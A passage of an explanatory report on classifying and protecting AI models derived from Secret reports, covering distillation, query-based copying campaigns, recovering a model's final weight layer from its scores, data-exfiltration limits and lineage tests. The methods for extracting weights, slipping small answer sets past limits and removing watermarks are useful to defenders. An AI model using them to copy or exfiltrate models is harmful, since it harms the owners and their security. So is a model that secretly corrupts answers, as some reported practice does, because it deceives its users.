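If a second reviewer also missed 5.2 per cent, independently of the first, the 520 missed answers would fall to about 27. But both reviewers would probably overlook the same subtle paraphrases, so the number would be higher.

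The laboratory can also have experts check a random sample of the approved answers more carefully. If they examine 3,000 and find nothing classified, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.1 per cent of the set is classified, which could still be up to 500 answers in a set of 500,000.

Even if reviewers approve every answer, the training set may still be classified. If someone later finds a Secret answer in it, the laboratory must treat both the set and the student as Secret until an authority decides otherwise. Removing the answer from the set won't remove it from the student, so engineers should keep the exact set so that they can train a replacement without that answer.

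### Whether the answer set is a compilation

Even a perfect review of individual answers could miss something that the whole set reveals. For example, if the teacher gives detailed answers about one foreign ministry and vague ones about 40 others, the difference could show where the agency has a source, even though no single answer would look suspicious. The set could therefore meet the compilation test.

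The wording of the answers could also reveal what kind of text the teacher was trained on. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a program to recognise which of several public collections a passage came from. With three similar collections, it was right about 75 per cent of the time. It could also recognise text written by models trained on those collections. A foreign service that held some leaked reports might use a similar method to check whether the laboratory's teacher had been trained on similar reports.

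A student might make such a relationship easier to find. In *Connecting the Dots*, a model learned to name Paris from distances alone, and a student might similarly learn to state a conclusion that no single answer contains. The laboratory should ask both the student and its public starting model about any relationship that worries the authority. If only the student answers correctly, the training set is the likely source. The laboratory could then remove some of the answers on that subject, or make the coverage more even, and train a new student.

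### Whether the student restates the reports

On the broad reading of derivative classification, the student is Secret because its weights depend on the teacher's answers, and the teacher depends on the reports. The same reasoning would make every later model in the chain Secret, however little it revealed about the reports.

The narrow reading, which considers only what someone could recover, is again more convincing. But the usual presumption is weaker for this student because it rests on evidence about models trained directly on sensitive text, and this student trained only on text that reviewers approved. Classified information could still reach the student through classified answers that reviewers missed, conclusions drawn from many answers, or hidden patterns in the wording. Hidden patterns are unlikely to matter much because the student has a different base model from the teacher and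 trains on text alone.

If the laboratory plans ahead, it can measure these risks together. Before training the teacher, engineers add invented secrets, called canaries, to the reports, repeating some of them several times. Reviewers treat the canaries as classified and remove any answer that reveals one. Engineers then test whether the finished student reveals any. If the teacher has learned 200 canaries and the student reveals three, real secrets have probably got through as well. If the student reveals none, that is good evidence, but not proof, that no real secrets got through.

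The engineer should protect this student model as Secret and refer it to an original classification authority, because no public rule or guide covers this case. The reviewers' approval of every answer is not enough reason to mark the model unclassified.

### Whether a capability guide covers the student

The review can also be irrelevant to the classification. Suppose an entry in a guide sets the same threshold as for the checkpoints, 30 planted flaws found out of 100. The teacher finds 58, the public starting model finds 6 and the student finds 34. The entry covers the student even if every answer it trained on was a harmless lesson in reading code. It would not cover the student if the student found only 22.

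An entry that protects only "the weights of the step 2,000 model" doesn't clearly cover a student with different weights. If the entry protects the ability, engineers should test the finished student for it, since a student can learn a skill from answers that seem unrelated to it.

These rulings are inferences, apart from the requirements to follow a guide that covers the file and to refer a file that none covers.

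| Student | Ruling | "Derived From" line |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on classified or unreviewed answers | Secret | The answer set |
| Trained on the teacher's probabilities | Secret | The probability file, or the step 2,000 file if nobody saved the probabilities |
| Trained on the text of 500,000 reviewed answers | Protect as Secret and refer | Wait for the authority's decision |
| Meets a capability threshold in a guide | The guide's level, or a higher one if its sources require it | The guide and any classified sources |

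The authority could reasonably rule that the student trained on reviewed answers is unclassified if the student falls below any capability threshold, experts find no damaging relationship in the answer set, and the invented secrets don't appear in the student. The laboratory would have a much weaker case if it had started the student from the teacher's base model.

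## Copying a classified model by querying it

Cleared staff train the laboratory's student models with permission. Anyone else who can query the Secret model and save its answers could try to train one too, without the 140 GB weights file ever leaving its server.

Querying a classified model could expose facts, weights or abilities. An answer may state something from a Secret report. A large set of detailed answers may let someone calculate part of the model's weights or work out its design. Someone may also train a student model on the answers and reproduce an ability that an authority has classified. Limiting the number of answers protects abilities much better than facts, because copying an ability usually takes thousands of answers, while a single answer can reveal a fact.

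### Campaigns against commercial models

Companies don't classify their models, but attacks on them show what people attempt when they can see only a model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

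Google Cloud describes a smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI made similar accusations against Chinese companies in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee what they had detected.

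The numbers have since grown. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives these figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
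|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them together would count some traffic twice. All the companies' counts also measure traffic, not training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, and Moonshot may have saved only some of the answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. All these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China.

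### How much the copies gain

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale shows only that the companies find the US models' answers useful. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular company.

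*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects by someone who worked on the open model Olmo 3, makes a detailed case for doubting that distillation matters much. It argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter, but accepts that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges could meaningfully improve a model. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's comparable training set. However, a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, and the best models now also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own attempts and can't simply copy another's.

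The article's objection about volume was based on the February figures. It no longer applies, because DeepSeek's July traffic was about 80 times larger and came in only two weeks. The article's other objections still apply. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports the same disagreement among its sources. A US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data.

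A classification authority needs to know whether an outsider could copy one classified ability, which may take far less data than building a leading model. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which Shanghai researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a student model can help someone reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

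A student model picks up a teacher's skills from unrelated answers most easily when the two share a base model. The laboratory avoided this with its own student, but an outsider who knows which public model the laboratory started from can download it and use it as the student. An authority could therefore have a good reason to protect information about which public model the laboratory used, even though the model itself is unclassified.

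### The government's response

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, signed a memorandum on behalf of the office. According to Just Security, it included promises to share information with companies, develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Axios reports that Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require a public list of companies that extract American models and would allow, but not require, the President to impose sanctions on them.

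The security agencies' September advisory recommends improving detection, altering answers to suspected copiers and sharing more intelligence between companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation.

These measures treat distillation as a trade, fraud and intellectual property issue. An agency with a classified model can also use classification rules, but mostly to control its own staff and systems before anything leaks.

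### Calculating weights from answers

Outsiders have also recovered a small part of a commercial model's weights, using a method described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024). The method relies on the model's last step, which turns a list of internal numbers into one score for every word in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much longer than the list, so the scores can't vary independently.

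Suppose a tiny model has two internal numbers and a vocabulary of three words. Its last table of weights sets the score for "north" to the first number, the score for "south" to the second, and the score for "east" to the first plus twice the second.

| Prompt | north | south | east |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 6 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that "east" always equals "north" plus twice "south". This shows that the model has only two internal numbers and reveals how the last table combines them. With a real model, the outsider collects scores for several thousand prompts and uses standard linear algebra to count the independent patterns. The count is the model's width, and the patterns give the last table in a scrambled but mathematically equivalent form.

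The team recovered the whole last table of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering that model's last table would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then made the attack harder, chiefly by restricting the interface features that had let users work out the scores.

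The method doesn't recover the layers beneath the last table. If the laboratory's model is 8,192 numbers wide and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the last table has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5 per cent of the model's total. Most of what the model learned from the reports is probably in the other weights. The model's design is public, so its width reveals nothing new. A guide for a model with a secret design should state whether its width and vocabulary are classified, because an engineer might otherwise give a partner an interface that reveals them.

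### Why a limit on outgoing data misses the answers

Some security teams limit how much data can leave a server, so that copying the weights would take weeks and staff would have time to notice. Text is much smaller. At about four bytes per token:

```
500,000 answers × 500 tokens × 4 bytes = 1 GB
70 billion weights × 2 bytes           = 140 GB
```

Suppose the laboratory allows 2 GB a day to leave the server.

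| What leaves | Size | Time at 2 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 140 GB | 70 days |
| 500,000 answers with 32 probabilities per token | About 49 GB | 24 days |
| 4-bit copy | 37 GB | 18 days |
| Text of 500,000 answers | 1 GB | 12 hours |
| Adapter | 0.4 GB | 5 hours |
| Text of 5,000 answers | 10 MB | 7 minutes |

The figure for probabilities includes two bytes for each probability and four bytes to identify its word. With a limit that protects the weights, staff would get some warning if someone took the probabilities, but almost none if someone took the text or the adapter. Compressing the text would make it even smaller.

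Interconnects estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for the largest commercial campaigns. At four bytes per token, that is 600 to 1,600 GB, several times the size of the laboratory's model. A data limit could catch copying on that scale, but someone copying only one narrow ability would need far less data.

The laboratory can do better by basing the limit on normal use. If 400 analysts each ask 30 questions a day and the answers average 500 tokens, the answers total only 24 MB a day. With a separate limit of 50 MB a day for answers, copying out the 500,000 answers would take 20 days. The 5,000 answers would still fit into an ordinary day's traffic. No limit on volume will stop a user from taking out a single sentence.

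### What changes on a classified network

The commercial campaigns depended on thousands of accounts with false identities. On a classified network, each account should belong to a cleared person whom the security office can identify, and the system should log every question. Blocking someone is therefore much more effective, because they can't open another account. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two models that the general public couldn't use. This fits the view that restricting access helps, although some attempts may have gone undetected.

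Volume is also easier to interpret. An analyst asking 30 questions a day would need about 45 years to collect half a million answers, and all 400 analysts together would need 42 days. A program collecting an answer every ten seconds would need 58 days. But AI agents, which are programs that use a model repeatedly to complete a task, can legitimately send thousands of requests in an afternoon. The laboratory should count an agent's requests against the person responsible for it. It should also register approved distillation projects in advance, since they would look the same as an attack in the logs.

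Engineers often test a model through interfaces that show probabilities, scores or activations. These give someone copying the model much more information per answer than the analysts' chat window does. Few people should have access to these interfaces, and staff should log and protect the output as carefully as the probability files from distillation.

Allies are harder to monitor because the laboratory may see only one account for hundreds of people in a partner government, and the answers may stay on the partner's servers for years. Before granting access, the laboratory should agree with the partner on whether it may train models on the answers, how it must classify the results, and who can inspect the logs. Commercial terms often restrict training competing models, but a government agreement written for documents may not mention training.

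Answers can also leave through approved channels. Suppose reviewers approve 200 answers a week for use on an unclassified network. After a year they will have approved 10,400, about twice as many as in the Shanghai project, and no reviewer will have considered them as a set. The laboratory should keep a running record of exported answers, sorted by subject, and ask an original classification authority to set a threshold at which someone must review the whole collection.

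### How well the defences work

A limit on queries slows attempts to copy a model's abilities. If each person is limited to 100 answers a day, one user would need nearly 14 years to collect 500,000 answers but only 50 days to collect 5,000. Several users working together would need less time. The limit does little to protect facts, because a user who knows what to ask may need only one question.

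Withholding probabilities has stronger experimental support. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, a student learned part of an arbitrary function from its teacher's probabilities but nothing useful from text alone. Withholding probabilities also removes the easiest way to recover the last table of weights. Most analysts have no use for these numbers, so the laboratory should remove them from the ordinary interface. This won't completely prevent distillation, because students in the commercial campaigns learned from text.

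Companies also hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because that reasoning makes especially good training material. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer safeguard. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning encrypted, and now checks that a customer hasn't altered the earlier conversation before Claude reuses that reasoning. The check applies to all API customers on Anthropic's two newest models and to newer customers on four earlier ones. Some developers have to rewrite their software, and the temporary workaround can make the model generate much more text.

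A laboratory may need to inspect the reasoning to supervise the model. It could save the reasoning in a protected log that ordinary users can't see. That log would be an excellent training set, so it should have stricter access rules than the answers.

Changing answers to spoil a student model's training is more controversial. In June 2026 Anthropic began secretly changing some replies about AI development. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research its maker dislikes. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and switched to openly sending flagged requests, including suspected distillation, to an older model. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

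That advice would be dangerous for a model that supports intelligence work. If software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 12,000 daily questions, analysts would get 120 altered answers a day and might put them in reports. An analyst who gets an open refusal can call the security office. Subtle errors would also spread to any student model the laboratory trained on those answers.

Monitoring has had some success. Google says it caught one campaign in progress, and Anthropic found MiniMax's before the company released the model it was training, though only after a very large number of exchanges. In September Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, its strongest public model, after safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then turned to models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. An agency that protects its newest model should therefore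 give the same protection to any older model with similar abilities.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, suggests a larger effect. One unnamed person said Z.AI had planned to release its next main model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The report doesn't show which safeguards worked. It is still useful evidence, because a delayed product is a better measure of a defence than the number of accounts a company has banned.

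### What classification can do afterwards

If Secret answers leave the network without permission, they remain Secret. Under section 1.1 of Obama's order, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify the same or similar information. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the Office of Management and Budget told federal staff that the leaked documents were still classified, even on public websites. The Defense Department tells staff not to confirm or deny classified information that appears in the media. This implies that its engineers shouldn't publicly confirm that a foreign model has learned something from the laboratory's reports.

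The laboratory's own model keeps its marking too. But an authority may later decide that secrecy no longer serves a purpose, particularly if a foreign student can do the same thing. The order requires officials to declassify information once it no longer meets the standards for classification. Until they do, an engineer may not remove a marking, even if a copy has leaked.

A foreign company's student model usually falls outside the order, because the United States government doesn't own or control its weights and nobody produced them for the government. If the student can state a fact from a Secret report, that fact is still the government's classified information, but the order gives the government no practical control over the company's weights. If the student has only acquired a similar skill and reveals nothing the government owns, the order may not cover anything in it.

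A contractor that trains a student model for the laboratory is producing it for the government, so the order can apply. An American company with no government contract is closer to the foreign company's position. If it trained a model on answers the laboratory had properly released, the government would probably have to buy an interest in the model or rely on other laws. It is also possible that no one disclosed classified information. If each answer was unclassified and no authority had classified the collection, the reviewers followed the rules.

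An agency that obtains a foreign student model for testing should keep its copy on a Secret system if it has good reason to think the model reveals the reports. The test results may be more sensitive than the model, because they would confirm which of its answers are true.

| What an outsider has | Status under United States rules | Rule or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers that state facts from the reports | Still Secret | Rule |
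| A foreign student that reveals those facts | The facts are still Secret, but the order doesn't give the government control of the file | Inference |
| A foreign or private student with a similar ability and no government information | Probably outside the order | Inference |
| A student made by a contractor for the government | The order can apply; follow the guide and the sources | Rule for the information; inference for the weights |
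| Any student that reveals Restricted Data | The information is Restricted Data, whoever made the student | Statute for the information; inference for the weights |

Restricted Data reaches further because its definition depends on subject matter, not government ownership. A private American company could hold a student model that reveals classified weapons information even if the company never had a government contract or a classified document. The information would remain Restricted Data even if it leaked, and the company should ask the Energy Department for a decision without publishing the model or sending examples over an ordinary network. The definition also covers a foreign company's model, but American officials could do little to enforce it abroad.

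## Recording and proving which model came from which

Every ruling so far depends on knowing a file's lineage, meaning the models and data it came from. The invented laboratory kept good notes, but a real engineer may find an unlabelled 140 GB file on a server whose owner has left. Without records, the engineer has to rely on statistical tests, which detect some kinds of descent much better than others.

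### What to record

Derivative classifiers must already list their sources, which is part of this record. For electronic information, ISOO also requires agencies to keep each classification decision traceable to the original classification authority. If an agency can't mark the information to show this, it must warn users not to treat it as a source and tell them whom to ask.

A list of sources isn't enough for a model, because the same reports can produce many different files. A usable record also needs:

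- the file's hash, size and format;
- the hash of every parent model, including any teacher;
- each dataset, with its hash, marking, declassification date and the order in which the program used it;
- the training dates and step number;
- the guide entry or source behind the marking;
- the person who decided on the marking, and when;
- every file that anyone later makes from this one.

If someone later discovers a Top Secret report in the training data, staff can use the last item to find every checkpoint, compressed copy and student that might contain it. Each format conversion needs its own entry because conversion changes the file's hash. The record itself may be classified because it names the reports and shows which public model the laboratory chose.

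Intelligence agencies have a further duty under 50 U.S.C. 3334m, *Additional responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for artificial intelligence policies*, which Congress first passed in December 2022. The policies it describes include minimum standards for documenting synthetic (program-generated) data when an agency uses a model trained on it. A teacher model's answers are synthetic data, so an intelligence agency would have to document the student's training set to those standards. The policies also cover tracking the systems and processes affected when an agency retrains or retires a model, and include guidance on modifying models that a third party trained. Following these policies doesn't determine a file's classification.

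Here is a record for the laboratory's student, with invented dates and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Student model |
|---|---|
| File | 8 billion parameters, 16 GB, hash 7c1e…a904 |
| Starting weights | Public 8-billion-parameter model, hash 03bd…5f12, unclassified |
| Teacher | Step 2,000 file, hash e85a…c770, Secret until 30 November 2051 |
| Training data | Text of 500,000 teacher answers, hash 41f6…9b3d; reviewers judged each answer unclassified |
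| Data behind the teacher | 20,000 Secret reports, listed in the teacher's record |
| Dates | Teacher wrote the answers 4–8 January 2027; student trained 1–3 March 2027 |
| Guide entry relied on | None covers this file |
| Marking | Secret, tentative; nobody may use the file as a source for derivative classification |
| Decision | J. Rivera referred the file on 4 March 2027; authority's decision due by 3 April |
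| Files made from it | None |

Records can be wrong. The documentation for one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model lists a deduplicated version of a public dataset as the training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found overwhelming statistical evidence that the model had trained on the version with duplicates. Agencies should therefore test a sample of their records even when the records seem complete.

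### Comparing weights

Most lineage tests produce a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the two models were unrelated. A tester who acts only on p-values below 0.01 should wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unrelated models, if the test's assumptions hold.

If the tester has both files, the weights give the clearest evidence, as Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues showed in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that run side by side. Their order is arbitrary and comes from the random weights at the start of training. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the two orders agree. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, the models probably share an ancestor. With four units, that would happen by chance once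 in 24 tries, but with thousands it essentially never would.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design, which make 210 pairs. They identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which the later model had trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also correctly classified two models as unrelated that had been trained in the same way on the same data but from different random starting weights.

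Anyone can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's outputs. A second version handles this by checking whether two weight matrices in each layer, which have to be shuffled together, show the same reordering. This version has no guaranteed false-positive rate, but its results for 141 unrelated model pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, and it can compare models with different architectures.

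A positive result shows that two models share an origin, but not which came first. This is a serious limitation for the laboratory because its Secret model started from a public one, and every other fine-tune of that public model would also test as related to the Secret model. The tester could subtract the public weights from both files and compare what remains, but the published p-values don't cover that use. A distilled student tests as unrelated to its teacher because they don't share weights.

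*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach, a program trained to read a model's weights and predict which ones fine-tuning changed. It made half the error of earlier programs of its kind, and reordering the hidden units doesn't affect it. An engineer who has the parent model can get the same information by subtracting its weights, so the program would be most useful when the parent is missing. The experiments used small models built for the purpose, and they don't provide a false-positive rate that an agency could apply to a 70-billion-parameter model.

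### Comparing answers

A tester who can only send queries can check how often two models choose the same next word. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the suspect with its possible parent and with a set of unrelated control models. Suppose that on 3,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the possible parent 40 per cent of the time and with the closest control 35 per cent of the time. The usual statistic for comparing two proportions is:

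```
z = (0.40 − 0.35) ÷ √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625 ÷ 3,000) = 4.0
```

The average of the two rates is 0.375, and 0.625 is 1 minus that average. A value of 4 or more would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tries.

The researchers set the overall risk of a chance result at 5 per cent. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents the test named were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships. But the 5 per cent limit covers only luck in the choice of prompts. Two unrelated medical models may agree often because they learned from similar textbooks, and using more prompts makes the test more likely to mistake that similarity for descent. With four randomly chosen controls on the more varied collection, fewer than 10 per cent of the parents the test named were correct. Heavy fine-tuning or deliberate changes to the answers can also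 hide a real relationship.

If a model has several ancestors, naming only the closest match will miss the others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for producing a set of possible ancestors that should include all the true ones at a chosen level of confidence.

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of similar training data by testing for the order in which a model saw its data. Models tend to predict text better when they have trained on it recently, so a descendant should be slightly better at predicting text from late in the original model's training run. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, and the p-value is exact. The p-value was about one in 100 million or lower for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tunes tested. The three models with the weakest results had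 also become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

This test could help the laboratory distinguish descendants of its Secret model from other fine-tunes of the public one, because only its own run used the reports in that order. With 20,000 shuffled reports, a correlation of 0.03 between order and predictability would have a p-value of about one in 90,000. A correlation of 0.01 would have a p-value of about one in 13, which is weak evidence. Most correlations in the study were between 0.001 and 0.1, so 20,000 reports might not be enough.

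The queries would also contain text from Secret reports, so the laboratory could run the test only on a copy of the suspect model held on a Secret system. To test a model on someone else's server, it could use unclassified documents that it had mixed at random into its own training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues make a similar suggestion for companies that don't want to disclose all their data.

### Planting marks in advance

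A developer can make a later test much easier by planting secret responses in the model before anyone copies it. For example, the developer might train the model to answer each of ten odd phrases with a different random six-digit number. The test then counts the correct responses. An unrelated model would have about a one in 100,000 chance of getting at least one right with one try per phrase.

Further training may remove the responses, although the backdoors planted in small text classifiers usually survived adapter training. Anyone who discovers the phrases can train the model to stop responding to them, or train another model to respond to them and cast suspicion on its maker. The laboratory should therefore keep some phrases unused, so that one investigation doesn't expose them all.

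Developers can also mark a model's text. In a common method, the software secretly divides the vocabulary into two lists for each word it writes and slightly favours one. If the lists are equal, 1,000 words of ordinary text should contain about 500 from the favoured list. A count of 560 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. This watermark doesn't help if a thief has the weights, because the thief can generate text without the marking software. It may help if someone trains a student model on marked answers, but paraphrasing the answers before training can remove the mark, and later training can weaken it.

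### Detecting distillation

A student that started from different weights has no shared hidden units to find, so a tester has to look for the teacher's habits in the student's predictions. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of the same model:

```
score = earlier version's error on the teacher's answers − suspect's error on them
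```

Suppose the earlier version's error on one teacher's answers is 1.20 and the suspect's is 0.95, which gives a score of 0.25. If the next-best candidate teacher scores 0.08, the margin is 0.17. The tester reports distillation only if the margin is clearly above a threshold on two separate sets of prompts and the same teacher scores highest on both.

When the researchers knew that the true teacher was among ten candidates, they identified it for all seven real students they tested. When they allowed for the possibility that it was absent, they detected distillation in six. They made no false accusations when they removed the true teacher from the list.

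The results depended heavily on having suitable examples for setting the threshold. In experiments with 19 students that the team trained itself, the test made no false detections when the examples included other students of the same teacher, but it named a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases when they didn't. One threshold set from those experiments gave the right answer in only 15 of 28 real-world cases. The test also missed 6 of the 7 students of a teacher that doesn't write out its reasoning. When the researchers hid another teacher's written reasoning and used only its final answers, they could no longer identify that teacher at all. This limits outside investigators more than the laboratory, which can see everything its own model writes.

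Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, take a more expensive approach that gives a known false-positive rate. They trained 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions. They then checked which group the suspect resembled across 500 questions. The p-value is:

```
p = (1 + number of ordinary models that score at least as high as the suspect) ÷ (50 + 1)
```

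The test identified every distilled suspect with a false-positive rate of about 2 per cent. That is roughly the lowest rate that 50 ordinary models can establish, and establishing a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 1,000 models. The result came from combining all 500 questions, as a single question was nearly useless. Training on paraphrased reasoning weakened the signal, but the test still identified those suspects when the false-positive limit was raised to 5 per cent.

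The method assumes that the questions were in the suspect model's training data and that the tester can imitate how the developer trained it. An agency with complete logs might meet the first condition, but it would usually have to guess the training process.

| Test | What the tester needs | False-positive rate | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of hidden units | Both weights files, with the same design | Exact, set by the tester | Shuffling the units |
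| Matching reorderings | Both weights files | Close to the chosen rate in 141 unrelated pairs, with no guarantee | No disguise tried so far, but nobody can try them all |
| Matching next words | Queries and good control models | Nominally 5%, higher with poor controls | Heavy fine-tuning or altered answers |
| Training order | Queries and a log of a shuffled training run | Exact, set by the tester | Further training that badly damages the model |
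| Secret responses | Marks planted before the copying | Tiny if the responses are random and secret | Removing the marks, or copying them elsewhere |
| Comparison with an earlier version | The teacher's reasoning and the suspect's earlier version | 0 of 19 with a familiar teacher, 5 of 19 with a new one | Hidden reasoning or unusual instructions |
| Comparison with trained examples | The teacher, query logs and dozens of new models | About 2% with 50 examples of each kind | A different training method |

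The engineer should first search the records for the hash of the unlabelled file on the server. If there is no match, the engineer should compare the file's weights with those of every recorded model of the same size. Tests for distillation come last, because they are the least reliable and a student model could have come from any teacher.

### The dispute over Pangu

A public argument in July 2025 showed that a similarity score is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

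*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models by the standard deviation of their weights. It calculates this separately for four attention matrices in each layer, which gives four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations between the curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

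Yoon and colleagues also tested the method on models known to be related. The curves stayed almost the same when Nvidia fine-tuned a Llama model. They remained similar when Alibaba turned an ordinary Qwen model into a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parts for each word. HonestAGI accused Huawei of making the same kind of conversion.

Huawei's published code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the technology site TMTPost. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, lists a report that a former employee also accused Huawei of reusing parts of Qwen.

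Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It also said that it had made its own design innovations and that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, The Decoder reports.

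Huawei's explanation could account for the copyright notice, because a company can reuse another's code and still train its own weights, but it doesn't account for the correlation. However, 12 models are too few to show how often unrelated models score above 0.9, and smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that a method abbreviated as PDF gives high scores even to models with separate origins. PDF is probably what Yoon and colleagues call parameter distribution fingerprinting, the method that produced the 0.927 correlation. If so, that correlation is much weaker evidence than it seemed.

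The accusation therefore justified an investigation but didn't prove that Huawei had copied the weights. Both companies have published their models, so researchers could compare individual hidden units, which would be far more informative than comparing one number per layer.

### What a positive result justifies

Even a test with a known and low false-positive rate can produce mostly false hits when true descendants are rare. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 public models, of which five really descend from its classified model. The test detects 90 per cent of true descendants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

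```
true hits  = 5 × 0.90   = 4.5
false hits = 995 × 0.01 = about 10
```

Only about 31 per cent of the hits are real, and the test has about a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one of the five descendants. If the false-positive rate were 2 per cent, there would be about 20 false hits.

The same hit is more likely to reflect actual copying if investigators already had good reason to suspect it. If a contractor had access to the weights and investigators put the chance of copying at 50 per cent before this test, a hit raises it to about 99 per cent.

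After screening, the agency should run a second test of a different kind on each flagged model. If the second test were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, about 98 per cent of the models flagged by both would be true descendants. Two tests that compare answers would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second should compare weights if the agency can get them.

A single hit from a broad screen justifies that second test and a search for records, but not an accusation. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) warns that people can misuse similarity scores to make unsupported accusations, even though its own method ranked the true parent first for all 22 models tested. An agency that announced a hit might also reveal that its classified model exists.

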